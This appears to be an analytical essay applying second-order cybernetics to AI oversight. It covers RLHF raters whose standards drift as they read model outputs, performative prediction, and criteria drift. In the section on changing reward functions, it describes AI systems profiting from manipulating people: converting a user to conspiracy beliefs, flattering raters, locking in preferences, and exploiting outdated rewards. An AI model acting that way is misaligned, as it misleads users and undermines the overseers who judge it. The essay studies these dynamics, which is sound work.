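# Second-Order Cybernetics and AI Overseers Who Are Changed by the Models They Judge

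## Second-order cybernetics and the people who oversee AI

Second-order cybernetics is the study of feedback systems that include the person observing them. Cybernetics began in the 1940s as a general science of how machines, animals and organisations steer themselves, and most of its early practitioners wrote as if they stood outside whatever they were studying. Between about 1968 and 1975, a small group including the physicist Heinz von Foerster and the anthropologist Margaret Mead dropped that assumption. In their version, the observer and the system affect each other. The older approach became known as first-order cybernetics.

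The idea applies to artificial intelligence because developers build human judgement into their models. An overseer is any person, group or system whose judgement of a model affects how a developer trains it, whether the developer releases it, or what it may do afterwards. A contractor who picks the better of two chatbot answers is an overseer, and so is a company board voting on a launch. Models may also change their overseers. Somebody who reads model outputs all day may start to expect different things from them, check them less, or fall out of practice at the work itself. The next model then learns from somewhat different judgement, even though nobody chose to change it.

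### The thermostat

Cybernetics textbooks usually explain feedback with a thermostat. A householder sets the dial to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the air temperature, and a switch turns the boiler on below 20 and off above 20. The heat changes the air temperature, the sensor measures it again, and the room stays near 20 degrees without anyone attending to it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the design of AI agents, gives the general rule as u = K(r − y), where r is the setting, y is the measured temperature, K is the strength of the response and u is the correction sent to the boiler. (A household thermostat is a crude case, because its correction is either full or zero.) This is negative feedback, meaning that the correction opposes the error. Positive feedback adds to the error.

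The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville (2004) argued in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* that a thermostat's switch and the boiler control each other. In everyday speech the switch controls the boiler, but the boiler's heat also makes the switch turn on and off. Control therefore lies between them, and whoever describes the system assigns the roles of "controller" and "controlled". *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out* (Glanville, 1982) had put the point a little more carefully, saying that the heating "at least partially" controls the thermostat. The control is only partial because the weather also warms and cools the room.

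Glanville attributes the opposite view to a habit from physics. Early cyberneticians thought in terms of energy, and the signal that returns to the sensor carries very little energy compared with the boiler's output, so they treated the return path as negligible. But the return path matters as much as the outgoing one when both are considered as information.

An obvious and good objection to Glanville's example is that the boiler flips the thermostat's switch but never moves its dial. The householder chose 20 degrees, and the dial stays there whatever the boiler does, so the two parts are not equals after all. The example shows influence running both ways, but not a standard that changes. An overseer who has slowly come to accept worse answers is more like a thermostat whose dial drifts towards the temperature of the room, and which would register success even in a freezing house. To get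 from Glanville's thermostat to this one, we have to ask who sets the dial and what happens to them, so the account has to include the observer.

### Who stands inside the box

The question came up early in cybernetics, which took shape at the Macy conferences, a series of meetings from 1946 to 1953 that brought mathematicians and engineers together with psychiatrists and anthropologists. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948. Its first models were target-seeking missiles, which measure the angle between their heading and the target and steer to reduce it. In *For God's Sake, Margaret* (Brand, Bateson and Mead, 1976), a conversation with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and the editor Stewart Brand, Margaret Mead recalled that the conferences had changed how she saw a mother and child. Earlier accounts, she said, had put too much weight on the baby's temperament, to which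 the mother responded, and had missed how much the mother's next move depended on what the child had just learned. Both mother and child learn in this loop, so it resembles a rater and a model much more than a missile does.

Mead also wanted cyberneticians to apply the idea to themselves. Sweeting (2025), in *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes*, recounts that Mead went to a founding meeting of a systems-theory society in Atlanta in 1955 and suggested that the members use their theory to plan the society, and they laughed. Mead tried again in a 1967 address to the new American Society for Cybernetics. The printed text, Mead (1968), in *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, ends with practical questions about how many members to have, how to keep the society from growing steadily older, and whether to plan for it to dissolve in ten years. Von Foerster, who was editing the proceedings,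 chose the title because he could not reach Mead, who was away on fieldwork. Sweeting thinks Mead's proposal was broader and more practical than what von Foerster later made of it, and the address does read that way, since it is about running an organization that ought to be governed by its own ideas.

Von Foerster separated the two approaches by their subject matter. In his definition, the first-order approach studies systems that somebody observes, while the second-order approach studies systems that do the observing. *Second-order Cybernetics* (Scott, 2004) dates this definition to 1974.

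People still reproduce the two diagrams that Bateson drew on a sheet of yellow paper during the 1976 conversation. In one, a box has an input and an output, and an engineer works on it from outside. In the other, the box sits within a larger circuit that also contains the names Wiener, Bateson and Mead. Brand remarked that the engineer was outside the box and Wiener inside it, and Bateson and Mead each added that they were inside too. Bateson said the lines around the box were only conceptual. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) uses the drawings to distinguish the first-order approach from the second-order approach.

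A few pages later, Bateson and Mead quarrelled about cameras, and the quarrel is more useful for AI oversight than the diagram. Bateson disliked filming from a tripod because he thought the person behind the camera should move to catch what was relevant. Mead wanted long, unaltered runs of film, so that other people could have access to the material "as comparable as possible to the access you had". Bateson replied that no unaltered record exists. Mead answered that when they showed their films from Bali, other viewers had noticed things that neither the filming nor Bateson's ideas had put there, such as a limpness in the bodies. Mead had just placed herself inside the box, but she still wanted evidence that somebody else could recheck. Several of the remedies for changed overseers take Mead's approach, in that they keep an old output and have people judge it again later.

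### What an inside observer can know about goals

Glanville drew a much stronger conclusion from the observer's position. He argued that an outside observer who says a system has a purpose sees the system and a goal as two separate things, and sees the system move towards the goal, as a ship heads for a port. The observer connects the two and calls the connection purpose. When the observer is inside the system, the system, goal and observer all lie within the same boundary. Without a boundary between system and goal, the observer cannot make this connection, and so cannot establish that the system has a goal. A footnote clarifies that the argument neither denies nor confirms the goal's existence: "It merely argues that we can never know."

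In a short 1979 paper quoted by Sweeting, von Foerster wanted the observer who enters a system to be free to stipulate their own purpose. On his view, entering the system makes the observer responsible for the goal, whereas on Glanville's view the observer loses the means of seeing one.

Glanville's "never" seems too strong for AI. A developer can write down what a model is for before training starts, put the document away, and later give it to people who have not spent the intervening year with the model. Those readers also have to interpret the document, but they have not had the original judges' exposure to the model, and that difference matters most in practice. A narrower version of the argument survives. Suppose a rater approves 70 of every 100 answers in January and 85 in June. The model may have improved, or the rater may have become more lenient, and the approval rate would be the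 same either way. Settling the question requires a check from outside the loop, because the rater's present standard is itself in doubt.

Applying second-order cybernetics to AI oversight requires only two of its claims, that the observer acts on the system and that the system changes the observer. Von Foerster makes both in one sentence of *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991): "whenever I act, I'm changing myself and the universe as well". These are ordinary causal claims that an investigator can check like any other.

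Second-order cybernetics is usually paired with radical constructivism, which holds that people build their knowledge rather than copy it from the world. Von Foerster attacked objectivity as a way of avoiding responsibility, and divided people into discoverers, who find the rules of an independent world, and inventors, who make the rules up together. Whatever its merits in philosophy, the study of overseers doesn't need this doctrine and would have trouble with it. Finding that a rater has become more lenient means finding that the same answer now gets a higher score, which presupposes that the answer stayed the same while the rater changed. The common objection that second-order cybernetics ends in relativism applies mostly to radical constructivism.

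### Four kinds of overseer

The people and bodies that judge AI models fall roughly into four groups, and each group's judgements reach the model by a different route.

Raters have the most direct one. A rater scores or compares model outputs, often to produce training data. The best-known method for using such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers have the model write two or more answers to the same request, and raters follow written instructions to mark which is better. Many such comparisons form a record of the raters' choices, but a computer can't yet use that record to grade a new answer.

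Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and a common formula converts the scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B: 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, classes this step as an inverse problem, like reconstructing a signal from measurements, because the preferences have to be inferred from the choices.

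In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version. They may then collect new comparisons of the updated model's answers and repeat the process.

The formula has no term for time and treats all the comparisons as coming from one settled set of preferences. If the raters were stricter in the first week than in the tenth, the reward model fits something in between, with no indication that their standard changed. In every round after the first, the raters are also reading answers that their own earlier choices helped to produce. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey of control theory and language models, notes that recent reviews of RLHF describe human preference as a closed-loop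 signal. That description is accurate, but it covers only the model's half of the loop and treats the rater as a source of corrections.

Users become overseers when they approve an agent's actions. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps, such as running commands or editing files, with little human direction. Many agents stop to ask before a risky step. If the user approves a command, it runs immediately, and the agent works from the result. A developer may later train on the record of what users accepted and refused, and a company that finds its users approving nearly everything has a reason to make the agent ask less often.

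Outside evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities or bad behaviour and report what they find. They don't normally work on the model's training, but their findings can lead a company to delay a release, add a safeguard, or train the next version to stop doing what the test exposed. Earlier tests have therefore partly shaped the next model they evaluate.

The companies are the fourth kind of overseer. They decide which models to release and under what conditions, often following a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. They also write the raters' instructions, design the screen where users click "approve", and choose which evaluators get access and for how long. A change in a company's standards can therefore affect all the other overseers, who may notice only new guidelines.

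One person can hold several of these roles. An engineer might compare answers, approve an agent's commands and sit in release meetings, bringing the same altered expectations to each task.

### Cybernetics in recent work on AI

Several recent papers describe AI oversight in cybernetic terms. The most developed account is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It models human oversight as a control loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risks against the goals of oversight, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor the changed situation. The loop runs at several levels. In the paper's example, an AI tool flags possible bleeding in head scans. A radiologist overrules a false alarm on one patient, a clinical safety officer watches error patterns across many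 patients, and developers may retrain the tool. The framework counts retraining as an intervention, which connects a judgement in the clinic to the behaviour of the tool's next version.

The overseer receives information through this loop. The radiologist learns that the tool misses a certain kind of bleed and decides differently next time. The goals the radiologist judges by are set beforehand, like the number on the dial. Gaube and colleagues tested their framework, as a template, on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other, which is useful to know before anyone gets hurt. However, they were testing a planning tool and did not examine whether overseers' standards shift over a year of use.

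Other papers refer to second-order cybernetics by name, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, describes it as the question of who governs the governor. It also draws on an older principle, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that a regulator needs at least as many distinct states as the system it regulates. It reports that others have used this law to argue that an occasional audit cannot be the only check on agents that choose their own paths. Wang and colleagues apply the second-order idea to the agent itself, arguing that a sufficiently autonomous agent should watch its own reasoning for loops and misplaced confidence. They write this as a regulator R′ that uses the performance history of a first regulator R to select a new control rule for R.

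In both cases "second-order" means one more level, a person or machine that regulates the regulator. Bateson described such an arrangement in the 1976 conversation, without using the label. A ship's automatic steering keeps overshooting as it crosses the Atlantic, first too far south, then too far north. A second machine reduces the swings by measuring how fast the ship is correcting its error and easing off the correction. One can keep adding machines this way, and each can be as far outside the one below it as the engineer was outside the box. Adding a supervisor of raters is often sensible, but it does not by itself address the possibility that the supervisor, who reads the same outputs, is changing along with the raters.

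Johnson's (2026) doctoral thesis on AI evaluation, *Measuring the Machine*, comes closer to von Foerster's meaning. Johnson likens RLHF to first-order cybernetics and applies second-order cybernetics to evaluation, arguing that testing a model is always an intervention rather than a neutral reading. Johnson proposes to study loops in which machines, people and institutions shape one another's values, but measures only machines. One part of the thesis compares the answers of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, with those that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) likewise argues that oversight works in both directions, and that people should examine and sometimes restrain the demands they make of AI. However, it describes only the undisputed influence of human choices on the system.

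None of this work sets out to measure change in an overseer. Psychologists, specialists in educational testing, and engineers who study how operators behave around automatic machinery have measured such change, mostly without cybernetics in mind.

### Whether the theory adds anything

That last fact supports an objection. "The observer is part of the system" is close to a truism, and human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has studied the specifics for decades. The review in Gaube and colleagues reports that people are bad at long stretches of passive monitoring and fall back on rules of thumb. Explanations of a system's output do not guarantee that anyone understands it, and productivity targets can reward quick acceptance over careful checking. Designers can act on findings like these, but it is hard to say what they would do differently after learning that control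 lies between the boiler and the switch.

Even the moving dial appears in the work of Ashby, whom most would call a first-order cybernetician. In his model of ultrastability, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, a fast loop keeps a system within acceptable limits, and a slow loop changes the limits when the system keeps breaching them. It is therefore reasonable to ask what second-order theory adds.

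Much of this criticism is fair. Second-order cybernetics supplies no measurements, and its theorists were often more interested in knowledge in general than in any particular observer. The best reply is that older human-factors research could usually treat the machine as fixed while the operator changed. A pilot who stops checking the autopilot doesn't change how it works. But when a rater stops checking whether the sources in an answer exist, answers with invented sources begin to win comparisons, the reward model learns to score them as highly as honest ones, and the next language model is trained less strongly to avoid them. The rater's lapse then affects even users who never stopped checking sources themselves. An experiment that holds the machine fixed will measure the lapse accurately but miss its effect on later models, and testing a series of models against a panel of judges assumed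 to be constant will miss how the judges change.

Ashby's slow loop does not quite cover this case either. In his model, repeated breaches of the limits act as an error signal that prompts their revision. A rater whose standard drops to match the model's output sees fewer failures, so nothing prompts anyone to check whether the standard has changed.

The complaint that second-order cybernetics applies to everything can also be answered from Glanville's encyclopedia article *Second Order Cybernetics*. It treats the first-order approach as the limiting case in which the link from the observed back to the observer is weak enough to ignore, and says that this approach is often all one needs. This can be read as a rule for when to use the second-order theory. If a program marks a model's arithmetic against a fixed answer key, the model has no effect on the marking, and the first-order approach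 is enough, though people still choose which sums to set. If a person who has read several thousand essays by a model compares two more for helpfulness, the model may have a strong effect on their judgment. Where nobody has measured that effect, we don't know whether the first-order approach is enough.

The verbal theory can't show how strong the links are or where the loop ends up. Bateson knew of a case where such details mattered. During the First World War, the Quaker mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson worked on the mathematics of arms races while serving as an ambulance man. As Bateson recalled the model, each nation's rate of arming depends on the other's strength, and with only that assumption both sides' arms grow exponentially. Richardson then added a term for fatigue, the drain on each side's resources, and with it the race could either grow without limit or settle.

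## What happens when model and overseer adapt to each other

Richardson's model needs little more than a rate for each side, and a first model of a rater and an AI system can be just as small. Take a scale from 0 to 10 for how well an answer supports its claims. The model's behaviour, x, starts at 0, and the rater's standard, r, starts at 10. In each round, training moves x towards r by 0.4 of the gap between them, and reading the model's answers moves r towards x by 0.1 of the gap. (The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual rater.)

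After one round, x is 4 and r is 9, so the gap has fallen from 10 to 5. After two rounds, x is 6 and r is 8.5, so the gap is 2.5. The gap keeps halving as both numbers approach 8. Model and rater then agree completely, and a chart of the rater's complaints would show a training run that worked. It mostly did work, since the model covered 8 of the original 10 points, but the other 2 closed because the rater came to ask for less.

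Write a for the model's rate and b for the rater's. One round then gives

x′ = x + a(r − x)

r′ = r − b(r − x)

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that each round multiplies the gap by 1 − a − b. Meanwhile the quantity b·x + a·r stays the same throughout, because each round adds ab(r − x) to its first part and takes the same amount from its second. Once x and r have met, both must therefore equal

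(b·x₀ + a·r₀) / (a + b)

where x₀ and r₀ are the starting values. With the numbers above, this is 4/0.5, or 8. The rater's share of the movement is b/(a + b).

The gap depends only on the sum of the two rates. If the rates are swapped, so that the model moves 0.1 of the gap and the rater 0.4, the gap still shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5, but both now settle at 2. A developer who has recorded only the disagreement can't tell these two histories apart, even with more of the same data. One side has to stay fixed while the other is measured. Anchor items, which are old outputs that raters score again later, serve this purpose.

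The sum of the rates also determines whether the two sides ever agree. If it is between 1 and 2, they overshoot and cross each other on the way to agreement. If each moves the whole gap in every step, the sum is 2 and they swap places forever.

Suppose the company runs a short refresher course in every round, which moves the rater 5% of the way back to the original standard of 10. The rater's standard dips to about 8.3 and then climbs, and eventually both rater and model reach 10. In this simple model any steady pull toward 10 is enough, however weak, because the rater's standard, r, can only settle where the pull is zero. But recovery is slow. By the sixth round the gap between rater and model is down to 0.3 and the project looks finished, yet the standard is still at 8.4, and the remaining shortfall takes about 17 more rounds to halve. The refresher course also has to be based on a source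 that doesn't drift, or the target of 10 will move too.

### Fixed points and eigenforms

A fixed point is a state that a repeated process leaves unchanged. In his account of perception, von Foerster suggested that the familiar objects of experience are the fixed points of our own activity as observers. The mathematician Kauffman, in *Eigenform*, writes this as O(A) = A, where O is the observer, treated as an operation, and A is the object. An object that the operation leaves unchanged is an eigenform.

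For example, if you repeatedly halve a number and add one, the results approach 2 whatever number you start with. Starting from 10, they are 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on. Someone who saw only the final 2 might think it depended on the starting number, but it depends entirely on the operation. Kauffman recommends starting from what is known about the observer and asking what such an observer could find stable.

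In the rater example, the operation is one round of training and rating. Every pair in which model and rater agree is a fixed point, such as (8, 8), (2, 2) or (0, 0). The pair they reach depends on where they started and how fast each moved. A rater who approves everything is at a fixed point with every model, including a terrible one.

We learn even less from knowing that a fixed point exists. Kauffman recounts an email exchange in which a colleague named Ranulph, almost certainly Glanville, asked whether every recursion has one. Kauffman first said no, since many processes oscillate and never settle, but then proved that the answer is yes. His proof applies an operation F over and over without end and calls the result J = F(F(F(...))). Adding one more F on the outside changes nothing, so F(J) = J. Kauffman calls this "a startling magician's trick", because it guarantees a fixed point for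 any process but leaves open what kind of thing it is. For the operation "draw a box around it", J is an infinite nest of boxes, which exists only in the imagination. A rater and a model that kept adapting to each other for years without settling would also have an eigenform in this sense.

The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was hopeless because a published forecast changes the economy it describes. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that forecasters can account for the effect of their own forecast. Suppose a party's vote share will be 30 percentage points plus half the share that newspapers forecast. If they forecast 60%, the party gets 60%. An accurate forecast like this must exist as long as the result varies continuously with the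 forecast. But its accuracy doesn't show that voters would have given the party 60% without the forecast, or that they chose well.

### Retraining on people who respond

Machine learning researchers took up the same problem much later. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data developers later train on. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

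The theory's main tool is the distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. For a language model, θ could be this month's version, and D(θ) the comparisons that raters make after reading its answers. This application is an extrapolation, since the theory was developed around loans, traffic and recommendations. Developers respond to changed data by retraining. They fit a new model to D(θ), release it, collect new data and fit again.

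A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own release produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model back. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error after its own release. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the coin responds to the forecast. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

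When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts 75% heads, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but heads come up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing error "steering," as opposed to "learning." The developer of a reward model could in principle also benefit from steering, since raters who have all come to like the same kind of answer are easier to predict than raters who judge independently. "Optimal" here means only that the error is small, so if raters have stopped caring about invented sources, an optimal reward model accurately predicts that indifference.

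Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, as if both were piles of earth. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, changes as the data or the parameters change. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a large γ means that the loss rises steeply around a single lowest point.

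Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. Curvature limits how far the shifting data can move the best model, and the condition ensures that each move is smaller than the last. In the coin example, the distance shrinks fivefold each round, as θ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching 0.25.

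Without the condition, retraining can fail. For example, raters might always want the opposite of what they have been getting. If the model's answers are long (θ at or above ½), they prefer the shortest possible (0), and if the answers are short, they prefer the longest (1). A developer who retrains on the latest comparisons will alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. No stable model exists in this example, which Perdomo and colleagues give in purely mathematical form, without the raters.

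Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by using "no-regret" methods. Regret is the total loss of the models a developer released, minus the total loss of the best single model chosen with hindsight, measured on the same data. With a no-regret method, the average regret per round falls towards zero. They prove that if the developer keeps all the models from such a run and picks one at random for each use, the mixture is stable to within the average regret. They assume nothing about how people respond.

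With the contrary raters, retraining on all the comparisons so far, instead of only the latest, is enough to make the models settle. Their values run 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and end up close to ½, which also happens to be the optimum.

This theorem is strong, but it is unclear how far it applies to AI oversight. Its guarantees for ordinary methods such as gradient descent assume a convex loss, and the loss of a large neural network is not convex. Companies also don't usually answer each customer with a randomly chosen earlier version of their model. A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), cuts the number of releases needed to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. That is a large reduction for a credit score with twenty parameters, but a language model has billions. The paper also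 shows that when people respond weakly enough to the model, averaging the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model, so the randomness is unnecessary.

A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small, but Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases a stable solution has the highest possible error after release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". The theory also doesn't give a value of ε for a pool of raters. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on real credit records, but they simulated the applicants' reactions.

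A performatively stable model has the same form as an eigenform, with retraining in place of the observer. This comparison is an interpretation, since Perdomo and colleagues drew their theory from statistics, game theory and causality, and von Foerster was writing about how an organism comes to perceive objects such as a chair.

### Raters who remember

The basic distribution map has no memory, so releasing the same model in January and again in June must produce the same data, whatever people saw in between. This describes raters poorly, because by June they have read five more months of answers.

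*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on both the model and the previous data. In one version, the new distribution is (1 − δ) times the old one plus δ times what the current model alone would produce. The rater in the opening example follows a rule of the same form, keeping 0.9 of the old standard and taking 0.1 from the model.

Memory can stop a loop from settling. In another of their examples, the data are a single number, the sum of 1, ε times the last value and ε times the model, and retraining sets the model equal to the latest data. If ε is 0.6, the model would settle at 2.5 without the memory term (ε times the last value). With it, a model that starts at 1 goes to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keeps growing. The old data reflect earlier models, so each model counts twice. This loop converges only if ε is below 0.5.

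Brown and colleagues analyse one remedy, which is to keep the same model in use until people have stopped reacting to it, and only then retrain. This helps when some groups hear about a new model later than others, and it can reduce how often the model is retrained. Once raters have stopped reacting, their comparisons are consistent, but the drawback is that by then they have adapted to the model as much as they ever will.

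Raters also change because they use rival chatbots, get new instructions and read the news. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) allows for such changes with a distribution map that can vary over time, partly through influences unconnected with the model. Judging may itself change raters. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A rater who has to pick between two nearly equal answers hundreds of times a week is in roughly that position. The rater's standard could then move even if the model stayed the same, and the two-rate example has no term for that.

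The no-regret result still holds under all these conditions, but its guarantee is limited. Farina and Perdomo extend it to data that depend in any way on the whole history of released models. They guarantee that no single model would have done better on the data that actually arrived. But if a series of models has worn the raters down, those data came from worn-down raters. The comparison leaves out how the raters would have changed if the company had released something else.

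A developer who did take that into account would be choosing models partly for their effect on people. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the version with memory this way, as a decision process in which the current data are the state and each release is an action. But the people in it are still only a source of data, and nobody asks whether they would want to change.

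### When the reward function changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent. The process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The agent looks for the actions with the highest total reward over a certain number of steps, called its horizon.

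They add to this the person's cognitive state, c, which covers beliefs, preferences, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. (They write it as θ, but performative prediction uses that letter for the model.) Each c has its own reward function, R_c, and the agent's actions can change c along with the rest of the world. The same step can therefore receive different scores, depending on which version of the person scores it.

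In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further one at +100. If the system then stops, he returns to his old self. The earlier Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, while the later Bob would want it always to show them, so no course of action is best under both reward functions.

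Suppose a system collects whatever score Bob gives at each moment, as a video site does when it trains on clicks. It loses 100 points on the first conspiracy video, regains them on the second, and is ahead from the third onwards. With a horizon of three steps or more, the best strategy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the changed person's long-run average score can exceed anything available without the change, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile for the system.

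Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably fix the problem. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets the click today but loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon would have included that loss.

RLHF comes closest to a different objective, which counts only the final judgement, because raters usually judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Under this objective, a rater's earlier objections don't count, so a model can score higher by flattering the rater, sounding confident or omitting a difficulty. In Bob's case, a single step is enough to make conversion the best choice.

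The natural response, measuring what people want before the system can influence them and training it on those preferences, leads the system to preserve them, whatever they are. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, the system's best strategy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he changes his mind. This is *reward lock-in*, in which the system entrenches the preferences recorded at one moment, even though the person might have good reasons to change. Carroll and colleagues give the milder example of Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking when starting to use a therapy chatbot, and the chatbot encourages them from then on.

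Updating the record of people's preferences may not undo this, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will say in the next survey that he likes things as they are. Never updating the record is no better. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) cites simulations in which people's preferences changed while the reward model stayed fixed, and the AI system came to exploit the outdated rewards or drift from its goal.

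### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which version of a person's judgement a system should serve when that person can change, and each way fails in at least one simple case.

| Notion | What counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's judgement at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's judgement at the end, applied to everything before it | Earlier objections have no weight, so any influence that ends in approval pays |
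| Initial reward | The person's judgement at the start | It leads to lock-in, and can leave the person permanently unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgements the person would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping the person improve on that path, and harmful influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | Judgement at each moment, with a ban on changing how the person's judgement develops | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
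| Myopic reward | The next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Only actions that every version of the person rates at least as good as having no AI | Where the versions disagree sharply, doing nothing may be all that remains |

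The unhappy person in the third row is Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him until he succeeds. Derek then finds that he dislikes being a poet, so the assistant's help has changed him into someone who no longer has the ambition. The assistant keeps encouraging him to write because it is still serving his original wishes.

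ParetoUD, the most careful of the eight, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", and "Pareto" means that the system picks a permitted strategy that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and suggest that where no action passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is fair for a system that shows people conspiracy theories, but the same rule could stop a tutor from teaching a pupil who doesn't want to learn.

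Carroll and colleagues use these toy examples to prove that each failure is possible, but they don't estimate how common it is. Even when an objective creates an incentive for a strategy, a given training run may never find it. During an ordinary RLHF run, the language model trains against a frozen reward model and has no live rater to influence. It can still pick up habits that worked on raters in the earlier comparisons, and experiments have tested for this directly. The slide in the two-rate example needs no incentive, because it happens whenever reading the outputs changes the reader.

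Raters are in one respect an easier case than Bob. Bob is a customer, so what he wants matters simply because he wants it. But whether a cited article exists is a factual question, and the answer doesn't change when a rater stops checking. For such questions, it is reasonable to treat one reward function as correct and a rater's later indifference as an error. This is harder to defend for tone, helpfulness or how much caution a medical answer needs, where the developer has little to go on besides what people think.

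Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how a person's judgement develops with the system and how it would have developed without it. In the opening example, a rater who had never read the outputs would have stayed at 10, so the influence is 2 points. Someone could measure this with a suitable comparison group, but the measurement wouldn't show whether the change was a loss. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in Bob's example, while keeping every number, can make the influence seem desirable. Bob might be a boy who hates practising scales and later wouldn't give up the piano. Likewise, the rater who began at 10 may have been insisting on a footnote for every sentence, and may have learned from several hundred answers that well-known facts, such as the boiling point of water, don't need one.

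## Criteria that change during judging, and when the change is an improvement

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *criteria drift* for cases where looking at outputs changes which qualities a person counts as good or bad. For example, a rater might stop asking for a footnote on the boiling point of water, and may well be right to do so. Criteria drift differs from a change in severity alone, where a rater looks for the same things but scores them more harshly or more kindly.

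They came across it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's answers. Developers use these checks because a product may send a model thousands of requests, and they can't read every answer. Some checks are lines of code, such as a word count, and others are instructions for a second model to grade the answer. In EvalGen, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reads the developer's prompt and proposes criteria in plain English, which the developer can edit or delete. It then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and EvalGen keeps whichever check agrees best with those marks.

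Nine people who built products on language models tried EvalGen over video for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The task was to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Seven went to the criteria before grading anything. One of them said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

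Five of the nine changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they saw kinds of failure they hadn't thought of, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people began with a rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, and marked down any answer that broke it. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted the rule to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant saw answers with "Nike" in place of "#Nike" and was no longer sure what the rule about hashtags covered. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said. Some people went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice marked down an answer that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

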